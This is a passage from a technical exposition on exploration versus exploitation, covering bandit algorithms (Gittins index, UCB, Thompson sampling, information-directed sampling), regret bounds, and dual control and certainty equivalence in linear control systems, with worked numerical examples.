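With one pull left, the known arm is better. With two left, the agent can try the unknown arm, pull it again if it pays, and otherwise switch to the known arm. The first pull is worth 0.5 on average, and the second is worth 0.667 or 0.55 with equal probability, so the total is

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.667 + 0.5 \times 0.55 = 1.108$$

This is slightly more than the 1.10 from pulling the known arm twice. With three pulls left, the same calculation uses the best values from the rows for two pulls. Trying the unknown arm first gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.35 + 0.5 × 1.10 = 1.725, compared with 0.55 + 1.108 = 1.658 for the best plan that starts with the known arm. The same method with ten pulls gives the figure of 6.37 good lunches for the visitor who reconsiders after every lunch.

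The horizon determines how much immediate reward is worth giving up for information. To calculate this, we can replace the known arm's expected reward of 0.55 with λ. With two pulls left, trying the unknown arm gives an expected total reward of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5λ, while staying with the known arm gives 2λ. The two are equal when λ is about 0.556. Similar calculations for other horizons give the highest λ at which trying the unknown arm is still worthwhile.

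| Pulls left | Highest average of the known arm that justifies a trial | Immediate reward worth giving up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.556 | 0.056 |
| 3 | 0.591 | 0.091 |
| 4 | 0.616 | 0.116 |

The result of a trial is useful only on later pulls, so it is worth more when more pulls remain and nothing on the last one. But a longer horizon does not always increase the advantage of trying the unknown arm first. With the known arm at 0.55, starting with the unknown arm beats starting with the known one by 0.067 whether three or four pulls are left. This is because an agent with four pulls can postpone the trial by one pull and still use the result.

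### Free evidence and evidence that costs reward

Suppose the agent could see one result from the unknown arm before its last pull, without using up a pull. It would choose the unknown arm after a success and the known arm after a failure. Its expected reward would then be 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.608, which is 0.058 more than the 0.55 it could expect without seeing that result.

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence can never lower a rational agent's expected utility. Let e_k be the possible results of an observation and U(a) the utility of action a. The theorem states that

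$$\sum_{k} P(e_k)\,\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid e_k] \;\ge\; \max_{a}\,\sum_{k} P(e_k)\,\mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid e_k]$$

On the left, the agent picks the best action for each result, while on the right it has to pick one action for all of them. The agent on the left can ignore the result and take that same action, so the left side cannot be smaller. It is larger if some possible result would change which action is best.

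Before Good, Frank Ramsey had made a version of this argument in an unpublished note, and the logician Janina Hosiasson had published a related one in 1931 (Torsell, 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*). *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves a similar result for an agent in a sequential problem that can consult more of its past observations before it acts.

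Good required that the cost of the evidence be negligible. In a bandit, the agent gets evidence by pulling an arm, which means giving up the reward it could have earned from another arm. With two pulls left, trying the unknown arm gives up 0.05 in immediate reward for information worth 0.058, so exploring is better by 0.008. If the known arm yielded 0.60, the agent would give up 0.10 for information worth only 0.033, so it should not explore.

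The theorem also assumes that observing does not change what the agent observes. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates how this can fail with a film scene in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When asked whether it is dry, he replies that he lit it a little while ago to check. Exploratory actions in an MDP can use up an opportunity in the same way. The Bellman equation over belief states accounts for this because it tracks the physical state along with the posterior.

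The guarantee can also fail when other people react to someone choosing to get information. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that extra information can reduce expected utility in games where actions change the probabilities of the states. For instance, an opponent who sees a player look at a card may play differently.

### The Gittins index

The optimal policy is much simpler to find for one class of problems. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) introduces the method with a puzzle called Pandora's box. An agent may open any number of boxes, each at a cost, but can keep the contents of only one. It already has an open box containing 10. Two closed boxes cost 1 each to open. Box A contains 14 with probability 1/2, and box B contains 18 with probability 1/5. Otherwise they are empty.

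The agent should open B first, but looking only one step ahead would lead it to choose A. If it could open only one more box, A would give an expected 11.0 after costs, compared with 10.6 for B. Because it can open the other box if the first is empty, starting with B gives 11.4, compared with 11.3 for starting with A.

The Gittins index g of a closed box is the amount in hand at which the agent would be indifferent between opening the box and stopping. For box A, ½(14 − g) = 1, so g is 12. For box B, ⅕(18 − g) = 1, so g is 13. An open box's index is the value of its contents, here 10. The optimal policy always chooses the box with the highest index, so it opens B first.

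We can compare each arm of a bandit with an imaginary arm that gives a fixed reward on every pull. The real arm's index is the fixed reward at which the agent is indifferent between the two, given that it can switch to the imaginary arm later. The break-even values in the table above are indices for a limited number of pulls. With unlimited pulls, an untried arm with a uniform prior has an expected reward of only 0.5, but its index is about 0.70 with a discount factor of 0.9 and about 0.87 with a discount factor of 0.99.

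The advantage of the index is that the agent can calculate it for each arm separately. Ten arms with 100 states each require 1,000 indices, while a table of values for every combination of states would need 100¹⁰ entries. *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation* gives this growth in table size as the reason treating the whole problem as one MDP does not scale.

Scully and Terenin's theorem requires that the arms are independent and that only the chosen arm changes. The agent must maximize expected total reward, and either the rewards must be bounded and discounted over an unlimited future, or the process must be certain to end on its own with finite expected rewards. If similar arms have similar rewards, pulling one arm changes what the agent believes about others, and the theorem no longer applies. It also fails in general with a fixed deadline, because each pull leaves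 less time for all the arms. The index can still be a good guide. Lattimore (2016) proved near-optimal regret guarantees for a fixed-horizon version in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, and one variant outperformed UCB algorithms and Thompson sampling in experiments.

An optimal policy does not always find the best arm. Suppose the known arm yields 0.55 per pull and the discount factor is 0.9. The index of the untried arm is well above 0.55, so the agent tries it. A single failure lowers that index to about 0.50, and the agent returns to the known arm permanently. The probability that the untried arm is better but fails on its first pull is about 10 percent, so the best possible policy has at least that chance of abandoning a better arm. It does so because the agent would expect to lose more reward by testing the arm further than it would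 gain from what it learned.

### Why the general problem is intractable

Exact planning requires considering every action the agent might take, every result it might observe, and every action it might take in response. With two actions and two possible results, each step has four branches, so 20 steps produce 4²⁰, or about a trillion, possible histories.

In a small bandit, many of these histories leave the agent with the same counts of successes and failures, so it can treat them as one belief state. With two arms and up to 100 pulls in total, there are about 4.6 million possible sets of counts, which a computer can handle easily. With ten arms, there are about 3 × 10²². In an MDP, the agent must also track the results of each action in each state, and its choices determine which states it can learn about next. O'Donoghue and colleagues note that even in very simple problems, the tree of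 actions, observations and updates grows exponentially with the number of steps the agent looks ahead.

Approximate planners avoid building the whole tree. The 2012 method simulates a sample of possible futures and converges to the Bayes-optimal policy given unlimited computation. However, O'Donoghue and colleagues warn that direct approximations can fail exponentially badly with too little computation. Another approach trains a network on many related tasks so that it learns to track its own uncertainty. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes methods that do this either implicitly, in the network's memory, or through an explicit approximate posterior. These methods shift much of the computation to training.

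### Optimism

Most practical methods use a rule for choosing the next action instead of a long plan. An optimistic agent assumes that each arm is as good as the data plausibly allow, then pulls the one that looks best. It can risk overestimating an arm because later pulls correct the error.

Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, built such rules from upper confidence bounds. For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, their bound for arm i after t rounds is essentially

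$$U_i(t) = \hat{\mu}_i + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_i}}$$

where μ̂_i is the arm's average so far and N_i its number of pulls. Their rule compares the current leader with one other arm at a time, and pulls the other arm if its upper bound is at least as high as the leader's average. Later UCB algorithms usually just pull the arm with the highest bound.

If rewards are 0 or 1, we can set σ to 0.5, the largest standard deviation they can have. Suppose that after 1,000 rounds, the unknown arm has paid 40 times in 100 pulls. Its upper bound is

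$$0.40 + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 1000}{100}} = 0.586$$

This bound is above 0.55, so the agent pulls the unknown arm again. If the unknown arm had the same average after 154 pulls, its bound would be just below 0.55 and the agent would choose the known arm. The unknown arm's bound rises slowly with t while the agent isn't pulling it, so the agent tries it again by about round 1,023. An unlucky start therefore cannot permanently exclude an arm, as it can under a greedy policy.

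### Thompson sampling

Thompson's 1933 method chooses each arm with the posterior probability that it is the best one:

$$P(a_t = a \mid \text{data}) = P(a \text{ is optimal} \mid \text{data})$$

The agent doesn't have to calculate these probabilities, because acting on a single draw from the posterior has the same effect. In the two-arm example, it draws a success rate for the unknown arm and pulls that arm if the rate is above 0.55. At the start, the probability of this is 45 percent. After one failure, low rates are more likely, and the probability falls to 0.45², or about 20 percent. After one success instead, it rises to about 70 percent.

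Uncertainty thus controls how much the agent explores. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) gives an example with three arms, which Thompson sampling chooses with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. A greedy agent would always take the first arm and never learn more about the third. An agent that dithers, adding randomness without regard to uncertainty, would waste pulls on the second arm, which is almost certainly not the best.

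In an MDP, the agent samples a whole environment at the start of each episode and follows the best policy for it until the episode ends. This lets it explore through a long sequence of coordinated actions. In the 20-room example, each sample is an arrangement of doors that fits everything the agent has seen, so the agent never repeats a mistake and needs at most 21 episodes.

Thompson sampling does not calculate the value of information. O'Donoghue and colleagues describe a problem in which one action always pays 1 and another pays a fixed but unknown amount, equally likely to be 2 or −2. The remaining actions pay slightly less than 1. Over a long horizon, an agent should try the unknown action immediately, which reveals its payoff at an expected regret of 1.5. Thompson sampling chooses the unknown action with probability one half each round until it has tried it, so its expected regret is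 2.

### Information-directed sampling

Optimism and Thompson sampling share a weakness because they take only actions that might be the best. *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) gives an example with K ordinary actions, one of which pays 1 while the rest pay 0. An additional action never pays more than 0.5, but its exact reward reveals which ordinary action pays 1. A Thompson sampler or UCB algorithm never takes this additional action, so with 1,000 ordinary actions it makes about 500 mistakes on average, while an agent that takes the revealing action first makes only one.

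Their alternative weighs the cost of an action against its information. Let Δ(π) be the expected regret in the next round if the agent picks its action using probabilities π, and let g(π) be the expected reduction in its uncertainty about which action is best, measured by entropy. The agent chooses the probabilities that minimize

$$\Psi(\pi) = \frac{\Delta(\pi)^{2}}{g(\pi)}$$

In the two-arm example, suppose the unknown arm has failed on its only pull. If the agent knew the true rate, it could expect 0.580 per pull by choosing the better arm. The expected regret is therefore 0.030 for the known arm and 0.247 for the unknown one, which has an expected reward of 0.333. Only the unknown arm provides information, so if the agent pulls it with probability q, then g is proportional to q, and the agent has to minimize

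$$\frac{(0.030 + 0.217q)^{2}}{q}$$

The minimum is at q = 0.030/0.217, or about 14 percent, whereas Thompson sampling would pull the arm about 20 percent of the time. Before the first pull, however, information-directed sampling chooses the unknown arm with certainty, while Thompson sampling chooses it 45 percent of the time.

The ratio leads directly to a regret bound. If Ψ is never more than some number Ψ̄, the regret in each round is at most the square root of Ψ̄ times the information gained in that round. The total expected information gain cannot exceed the agent's initial uncertainty about the best action, H(A\*), so the expected regret over T rounds satisfies

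$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \le \sqrt{\bar{\Psi}\,H(A^{*})\,T}$$

Russo and Van Roy measure information about the best action because information about the environment as a whole can be irrelevant. In their example, a shop can always satisfy a customer by displaying every product, but an agent rewarded for learning the customer's preferences would keep withdrawing favourites to find out what the customer likes next best.

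Valuing a pull only by how much its result would improve the next choice does not work either. Suppose one arm is known to have a success rate of 0.5, and another has a rate of either 0.75, with probability 0.2, or 0.25. One success raises the second arm's expected success rate only to 0.46, which would not change the agent's choice, so the one-step value of the information is zero. Two successes would raise it to 0.60, but an agent that looks only one result ahead never pulls the second arm, however many pulls remain.

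Optimism, Thompson sampling and information-directed sampling, in the forms given above, ignore how many pulls are left. On the last pull, the Bayes-optimal agent takes the known arm, but a Thompson sampler with no data still chooses the unknown arm 45 percent of the time. Russo and Van Roy accept this because they study long horizons, where the best choice in a given belief state changes little from one round to the next. Information-directed sampling can also require a lot of computation when there are many actions.

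### How much exploration is unavoidable?

Lai and Robbins also proved the logarithmic lower bound on regret mentioned earlier. It applies to any rule whose regret grows more slowly than every positive power of n, whatever the true means of the arms. For arms that pay 0 or 1, such a rule must in the long run satisfy

$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{R_n}{\ln n} \;\ge\; \sum_{k:\,\mu_k<\mu^{*}} \frac{\mu^{*}-\mu_k}{I(\mu_k,\mu^{*})}$$

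where

$$I(p,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The quantity I(p, q) measures how quickly the results of an arm with mean p show that its mean is not q. The rule has to pull each inferior arm k at least about ln n / I(μ_k, μ\*) times.

To see why, suppose the best arm has an average reward of 0.55 and another has an average of 0.40. A good rule must also do well in an alternative environment where the second arm's average is slightly above 0.55. If the rule wrongly abandoned the second arm there, its regret would be proportional to n, so the probability of this mistake must be at most about 1/n. The agent must therefore collect results until they are about n times as likely under the true environment as under the alternative. Each pull of the second arm multiplies this likelihood ratio by about e^I on average, so the agent needs to pull it about ln n / I times.

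Here I is about 0.045, which gives about 153 pulls of the inferior arm in 1,000 rounds and 305 in a million. Exploration never stops, but its share of the rounds falls from 15 percent to 0.03 percent. The optimistic agent above switched to the known arm after very close to 153 pulls. Lai and Robbins proved that their rules reach the limit as n grows.

The bound describes the long run and can be misleading for short horizons. If the inferior arm pays 0.50, the formula gives 1,375 pulls in 1,000 rounds, which is impossible. Over a million rounds it gives about 2,750 pulls, and the regret is about three times as high as with the arm that pays 0.40. Each pull of the 0.50 arm loses less, but the smaller difference takes many more pulls to detect.

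The limit also depends on what the agent knows in advance. Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013) showed that an agent choosing between two arms can keep its regret below Δ + 16/Δ, however long it plays, if it knows the best arm's mean and the gap Δ between the arms. An agent that knows the best arm has a mean reward of 0.55 can recognize an inferior arm from that arm's own results, so it does not get stuck on it.

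The discounted Bayes-optimal agent that gave up after one failure doesn't satisfy Lai and Robbins's condition, because its undiscounted regret can grow in proportion to time. It is still optimal for its discounted objective, which gives regret in the distant future almost no weight. How much exploration is unavoidable therefore depends on the objective as well as the environment.

### Does the answer depend on the prior?

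A Bayes-optimal policy is optimal only relative to its prior, and two priors with the same average can lead to different actions. In the two-arm example, suppose the agent's prior for the unknown arm is what a uniform prior would become after one success and one failure. The expected reward is still 0.5, but a success now raises it only to 0.6. With two pulls left, trying the unknown arm gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.075, which is less than the 1.10 from the known arm. Trying the unknown arm is worthwhile only if at least three pulls are left. An agent certain that the arm's rate was exactly 0.5 would never try that arm, so it would never find out if its belief was wrong.

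This is a serious objection to treating the Bayesian solution as the final answer. It is weaker against methods that keep exploring, because new data gradually outweigh a prior that does not rule out the truth. Lattimore's guarantees for the Gittins strategy also hold in each fixed environment, not just on average over a prior.

The main alternative is to minimize the highest regret that could occur in any environment M in some family 𝓜:

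$$\min_{\text{policy}}\;\max_{M\in\mathcal{M}}\; R_n(M, \text{policy})$$

The worst-case objective doesn't include a prior, but O'Donoghue and colleagues cite Abraham Wald's 1950 result that its admissible solutions are also Bayes-optimal for some "worst-case" prior. In their example, where an action's reward is either 2 or −2, trying that action immediately limits regret to 3, and no policy has a lower worst case. The same policy is Bayes-optimal whenever the prior probability that the reward is 2, multiplied by the number of rounds, is more than 3.

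Our two-arm example shows what such a prior can look like. With one pull left, the known arm has a regret of 0.45 if the unknown arm always pays, and the unknown arm has a regret of 0.55 if it never pays. To minimize its worst-case expected regret, the agent chooses the unknown arm with probability 0.45, which limits that regret to 0.2475 in every environment. The matching prior gives a 55 percent probability to a success rate of 1 and a 45 percent probability to a rate of 0, so both arms have the same expected reward. The agent takes the unknown arm nearly half the time, even though it has no later pull in which to use the information, because it is guarding against extreme success rates that are unlikely under a uniform prior.

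*Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) uses the link between the two objectives to turn bounds that hold for information-directed sampling under every prior into bounds on worst-case regret. The argument proves that a policy with low worst-case regret exists but doesn't construct one.

A worst-case agent also relies on an assumption about which family of environments to consider. If the unknown arm's success rate must lie between 0.3 and 0.7, the highest possible regret is 0.15 for choosing the known arm and 0.25 for choosing the unknown one. The worst-case agent then chooses the unknown arm with probability 0.375 instead of 0.45.

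## When can learning and control be handled separately?

Control engineers encountered the explore-exploit dilemma when they began designing controllers for systems they did not fully understand. In 1960, Alexander Feldbaum pointed out that such a controller must both direct the system towards a target and investigate the system to direct it better later. He called this dual control, and he showed that in principle planning over belief states gives the optimal controller. This calculation is usually intractable, so control theorists instead asked when a controller gains nothing by investigating, as *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026) recounts.

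The simplest way to separate learning and control is certainty equivalence, which means acting as if the current best estimate of the system were correct. One part of the controller estimates the system, and the other acts on the estimate, ignoring how uncertain it is. This can go wrong in two ways, because the controller neglects both caution and probing, the standard terms given in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1976). Caution means holding back because an action's effect is uncertain. Probing means acting to reduce later uncertainty, which is only possible if actions have a dual effect, influencing both the system and the controller's future uncertainty about it.

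### Caution and probing

Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate these ideas with what is perhaps the simplest possible system:

$$x_{k+1} = a x_k + b u_k + \xi_k$$

Here x is the state, u is the controller's action and ξ is random noise with variance Q. Suppose x is how far a room is from its target temperature, and u is the setting of a heating and cooling unit of unknown strength b. The controller knows a and can measure x exactly. Control engineers usually minimize a cost instead of maximizing a reward. In this example, the cost of each step is the square of the next state, with no added penalty for using the unit.

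If the controller's belief about b is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the expected cost of the next step is

$$\mathbb{E}[x_{k+1}^2] = (a x_k + \mu u_k)^2 + \sigma^2 u_k^2 + Q$$

A certainty-equivalent controller ignores the middle term and chooses u = −ax/μ, which makes the first term zero. A cautious controller minimizes the whole expression, so it chooses

$$u = -\frac{a\mu x}{\mu^2 + \sigma^2}$$

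Either way, it learns about b from the next state. Its new variance is

$$\sigma_{\text{new}}^2 = \frac{\sigma^2 Q}{\sigma^2 u^2 + Q}$$

A larger action therefore leaves less uncertainty, which is the dual effect.

Let a, x and Q all be 1, and let b have mean 1 and variance 9. There is then a 37 percent chance that b is negative and the unit works in reverse. The certainty-equivalent action is −1. Apart from noise, this moves the state from 1 to −3 if b is 4, and to 3 if b is −2. The expected cost is 10, compared with 2 for doing nothing. The cautious action is −0.1, with an expected cost of 1.9.

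However, the reckless controller learns far more. Its action cuts the variance of b from 9 to 0.9, while the cautious action cuts it only to 8.26. Tse (1974), in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, calls this kind of learning accidental, because the controller did not choose its action in order to learn.

Caution can prevent learning almost completely. If the variance of b were 99, the cautious action would be −0.01 and would lower the variance only to about 98. The controller's uncertainty keeps its actions too small to reduce that uncertainty much, which control theorists call the turn-off phenomenon. If the mean of b is not zero, learning and action stop entirely only in the limit of infinite variance, although Klenske and Hennig write that such a system will never learn or act. In the example, the cautious action is proportional to the state, so if noise eventually carried the state to 10,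 the action would be −0.1 and would halve the variance. If the mean of b is exactly zero, the cautious action is zero in every state and the controller never learns anything about b.

The cautious action is nevertheless optimal if only one step remains, because no later step can use new information, as on the last pull of a bandit. Probing can only help if at least two steps remain. The table shows the expected cost over two steps for several first actions, assuming that the controller updates its belief after the first step and then takes the cautious action.

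| First action | Expected cost of first step | Variance of b afterwards | Expected cost of both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 9 | 4.80 |
| −0.1 (cautious) | 1.9 | 8.26 | 4.66 |
| −0.2 | 2.0 | 6.62 | 4.52 |
| −0.3 | 2.3 | 4.97 | 4.62 |
| −1 (certainty-equivalent) | 10.0 | 0.90 | 11.97 |

The best first action is about −0.2, twice the cautious one. Compared with the cautious action, it adds 0.1 to the loss in the first step and removes about 0.24 in the second. The certainty-equivalent action removes about 0.8 in the second step but adds 8.1 in the first.

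Probing matters much more when the direction of an action's effect is unknown. Bar-Shalom and Tse simulated seven versions of a two-step problem in which a constant outside push drives the state away from its target. In one version, the mean of b is zero, so an action in either direction is equally likely to help or harm. Certainty equivalence and three other controllers without effective probing all chose 0 for the first action, learned nothing about b, and had an average cost of 24.10. The optimal first action was 1.67, which reduced the average cost to 17.60. By the formulas above, this action adds about 1.0 to the cost of the first step, but it cuts the variance of b from 0.5 to about 0.06 and lowers the cost of the second step by about 7.5.

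In the other six versions, a controller that was cautious but did not plan to learn came within 5 percent of the optimum, and within 1 percent in five of them. It also beat Bar-Shalom and Tse's approximate dual controller in all six. Certainty equivalence did worse, with a cost 37 percent above the optimum in one case. Bar-Shalom and Tse attribute the cautious controller's success mainly to the short horizon and to accidental learning. A controller that ignores the value of information may therefore lose very little if its ordinary actions are informative.

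Even for two steps, the exact expected cost has no closed-form expression. Klenske and Hennig's method, which builds on work from 1973, first plans a path using the current best estimate. It then approximates how future observations would change the costs near that path, and searches for the current action with the lowest approximate total cost. This roughly accounts for the value of information without planning for every possible observation.

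### When actions do not affect uncertainty

Estimation and control separate exactly in the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem with known parameters. In this problem, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the action, the objective is quadratic, and all the noise is normally distributed. The controller has only noisy measurements of the state, but it can estimate the state with a Kalman filter, which combines a prediction with each new measurement, weighting each by its reliability.

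Suppose an action u changes the state x to x + u plus noise of variance 1, and the sensor adds noise of variance 1. If the controller's uncertainty about x has variance 1 before it acts, its prediction of the next state has variance 2, and the measurement reduces this to 2/3, whatever the value of u. The controller knows exactly how much it added to the state, so a larger push moves both the prediction and the measurement without making either more accurate. As Tse explains, probing then has no value. The optimal controller uses the rule that would be best if the state were fully visible and applies it to the estimate.

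In this problem, the current state is unknown, but the effect of an action is known. When b is unknown, a larger action makes it easier to detect against the noise, because the action multiplies b. Adding the unknown parameters to the state does not restore the simple solution, because the combined system is no longer linear.

A small change to the sensor can also break the separation. In Corva's example, the variance of the sensor noise is 1 + x², so the sensor is most accurate near zero. If the controller's expected position after its action is 0, the variance of its position estimate again falls to 2/3. If the expected position is 2, the noise variance is about 5 and the variance of the estimate is about 1.43. The controller's action therefore affects how accurately it can estimate its position.

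In 1974, Bar-Shalom and Tse published a theorem that seemed to settle when certainty equivalence is optimal. Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, restate it for linear dynamics, quadratic costs and any kind of sensor. Let x̂_k be the controller's estimate of the state after k measurements, and let

$$\Sigma_k = \mathbb{E}\left[(x_k - \hat{x}_k)(x_k - \hat{x}_k)^{\top} \mid \text{measurements and actions so far}\right]$$

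be its remaining uncertainty. The theorem said that certainty equivalence is optimal for all quadratic costs if and only if Σ_k never depends on past actions. The "if" part is correct. Derpich and Yüksel found an error in the proof of the "only if" part and gave a counterexample.

In the counterexample, the state starts out normally distributed around 0. The sensor gives no information at the first step and reports only the state's sign at the second. The certainty-equivalent first action is 0, because the estimate is 0. Suppose that each action adds directly to the state and that the initial state and the noise each have variance 1, so the state has variance 2 when the sensor reports its sign. If the first action is 0, the two signs are equally likely, and the report reduces the expected variance to about 0.73. If the first action is 1.4, the state is probably positive, so the report is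 less informative and the expected variance falls only to about 1.12.

The action therefore affects future uncertainty, but the action that is best for control is also the most informative one. When the estimate is zero, the certainty-equivalent action is zero at any cost of acting. The original proof omits this case. It relies on the claim that the two actions could not coincide for every cost, because the certainty-equivalent action depends on the cost while the uncertainty does not.

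Derpich and Yüksel also proved that a weaker condition is enough for certainty equivalence to be optimal. Actions may affect uncertainty, as long as the average uncertainty is the same for all policies in some set that contains both an optimal policy and the certainty-equivalent one. For example, a sensor might be exact while the state stays within some range and noisy outside it. If the optimal controller always keeps the state within that range, it loses nothing by ignoring the dual effect of actions that would push the state outside it.

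Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, state a condition in terms of future cost instead of uncertainty. In their model, the controller takes an action u and observes y = θu + e, where θ is an unknown parameter and e is noise with variance 1. Its belief about θ has mean m and variance P. Any nonzero action lowers P by an amount η, so there is always a dual effect. But the action also moves m by a random amount with variance η, because the controller revises its estimate when it sees y.

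Let J(m, P) be the expected future cost for a given belief. If the certainty-equivalent action is best for the immediate cost, then it is optimal for the whole decision whenever

$$\mathbb{E}\left[J(m + \sqrt{\eta}\,w,\; P - \eta)\right] = J(m, P) \quad \text{for all } 0 \le \eta < P$$

where w is a standard normal variable. In words, learning about θ does not change the expected future cost. Suppose that J = m² + λP. Learning raises the expected value of m² by η and lowers λP by λη, so the two effects cancel if λ is 1. If λ is greater than 1, uncertainty is more expensive and the controller has a reason to probe.

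Under mild conditions, the cost functions that satisfy this equation are exactly those where J(m, P) equals the average future cost the controller would face if it were given the true θ. A controller given θ would gain nothing by learning, so the action's effect on learning doesn't matter. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for certainty equivalence to be optimal, since the future cost may vary with the action and still be lowest at the certainty-equivalent one. It also covers only one decision, so an engineer would have to verify it at every step to show that certainty equivalence is optimal throughout.

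### Exploring only while data are insufficient

The two jobs can also separate over time. Rantzer (2026), in *Minimax optimal dual control*, derives an explicit controller for a linear system with a single input:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t$$

A is known, but B is known only to lie in some set, with no prior over it. The set can include vectors pointing in opposite directions. The controller plays against an imaginary opponent who chooses B and the disturbances w_t to maximize the controller's cost. The controller guarantees that its total expected cost never exceeds a fixed multiple of the total squared size of the disturbances.

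Once the controller has enough data, it follows certainty equivalence and its actions are deterministic. Until then, it adds a random push to its action when it needs to learn about B. If the opponent could predict the push, it could choose a B that made the push harmful. Randomizing the push protects against this and still produces data about B.

In Rantzer's simulation, the system is unstable but starts in a region where the state shrinks on its own. The controller does nothing for three steps, even though it lacks sufficient data, because exploration is not yet worthwhile. It then randomizes for one step, quickly learns B and switches to certainty equivalence.

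An earlier paper, *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (Rantzer, 2025), gives an exact threshold for a more restricted problem. Actions carry no penalty, B is known except for its sign, and A is unknown except that it multiplies the length of any state by a known factor α. The controller calculates a score for how strongly past data favour the best-fitting model. If the score is at least 2α²|x|², the controller treats that model as true. Otherwise it randomizes, with an average action that shrinks in proportion to the score. In one dimension, a controller with half the required score could push at full strength in the direction it favours 75 percent of the time and in the opposite direction 25 percent. The threshold rises with the distance from the target because a push in the wrong direction does more harm when the state is farther away.

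These controllers are dual in Feldbaum's sense because the rule for when to stop exploring already accounts for both learning and control. The explicit solutions also depend on strong restrictions. The 2026 result requires a known A and a single input, and Rantzer lists removing both restrictions as future work.

### Learning an unknown linear system

Theorists have studied separation most closely in the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), where the controller measures the state exactly but A and B are unknown. A natural method is to estimate both from past data, calculate the best controller for the estimates, and add a little random noise to its actions.

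Certainty equivalence alone may not be enough. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) notes that running a near-optimal controller does not give enough information to identify the system. In one dimension, if the controller always chooses u = −kx, then

$$x_{t+1} = (a - bk)x_t + w_t$$

and the data reveal only a − bk. With k = 0.5, a system with a = 1 and b = 1 produces exactly the same data as one with a = 1.25 and b = 1.5. Adding noise to the actions breaks the fixed relation between u and x, so the controller can learn a and b separately.

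This noise can be small and untargeted, because small errors in the estimates add little to the cost. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019), by Mania, Tu and Recht, shows that the extra cost of the certainty-equivalent controller grows with the square of the error in its estimates. Suppose that a and b are both 1 and that only the next state matters. A controller that estimates b as 1.1 removes about 91 percent of the current state x instead of all of it, which adds about 0.8 percent of x² to the cost. An estimate of 1.05 adds about 0.2 percent, so halving the error cuts the extra cost by nearly three quarters.

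A rough calculation shows how much noise to add. Noise with variance v adds about v to the cost of each step. After t steps with this much noise, the squared error of the estimates is about 1/(tv), and so is the extra cost it causes. Leaving out constants that depend on the system, the total extra cost per step is

$$v + \frac{1}{tv}$$

This is lowest at v = 1/√t, where it equals 2/√t. Summing over T steps gives a regret of about 4√T. The average regret per step is therefore about 0.04 over 10,000 steps and 0.004 over a million.

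Umenberger and Schön, in *Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control* (2019), describe the result by Mania and colleagues as nearly optimal regret of order √T. Simchowitz and Foster, in *Naive Exploration Is Optimal for Online LQR* (2020), then proved that no method can improve on this order in general, and that certainty equivalence with added noise has the best possible dependence on the numbers of states and inputs, up to logarithmic factors. In this problem, an agent can therefore run its estimator and controller as separate modules and explore by adding noise to its inputs. A more sophisticated method can reduce the constants, but not the rate at which regret grows.

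The guarantee holds only if the initial estimates are good enough to keep the true system stable. Suppose that a is 1.2 and b is 1, and that the controller tries to bring the state to 0 in one step. If it estimates b as 0.4, it chooses u = −3x and the next state is −1.8x. The room then swings between too hot and too cold, by a larger amount each time. To prevent this, the estimate of b has to be between about 0.55 and 6. Umenberger and Schön therefore propose a controller that performs well for the best estimate but must also stabilize every system that the data leave plausible. It explores mainly to learn the parameters whose uncertainty rules out plain certainty equivalence.

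Once the system is stable, LQR is unusually easy to explore. Its dynamics are the same everywhere, so small movements around the target provide information about the whole system, and random noise in the actions is enough to reveal all the parameters. But in the row of 20 rooms described earlier, random actions almost never reach the last room, and what happens in the first room reveals nothing about the doors further on. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* adds a bonus for uncertainty even in LQR, to direct exploration towards what is still unknown, and the calculation remains about as simple as before.

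Errors can also be more expensive elsewhere. In a bandit, an error of 0.1 can lead an agent to choose an arm that is 0.1 worse, so the loss can be proportional to the error and not to its square. If an agent explores at random a fraction v of the time, the rough calculation becomes

$$v + \frac{1}{\sqrt{tv}}$$

The best v is now of the order of t^(−1/3), and regret grows like T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, this is about 10,000, compared with about 1,000 for √T, again leaving out constants. Optimistic methods and Thompson sampling keep worst-case regret close to the order of √T in bandits with a few arms because they direct exploration towards arms that might be best. The value of combining inference with control therefore depends partly on how much reward small mistakes lose.

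### Separating the estimator from the rule for acting

*The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster, Kakade, Qian and Rakhlin, 2021) shows that learning and control can be partly separated in both bandits and reinforcement learning. The agent can estimate the environment in a separate module, but it can't act as if the estimate were correct. It has to choose a policy by weighing possible regret against how much the policy would reveal about errors in the estimate.

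Let 𝓜 be the set of models that the agent considers possible, and let M̂ be its current estimate. For any model M, let f^M(π) be the expected reward of policy π and let π_M be the best policy. The decision-estimation coefficient is

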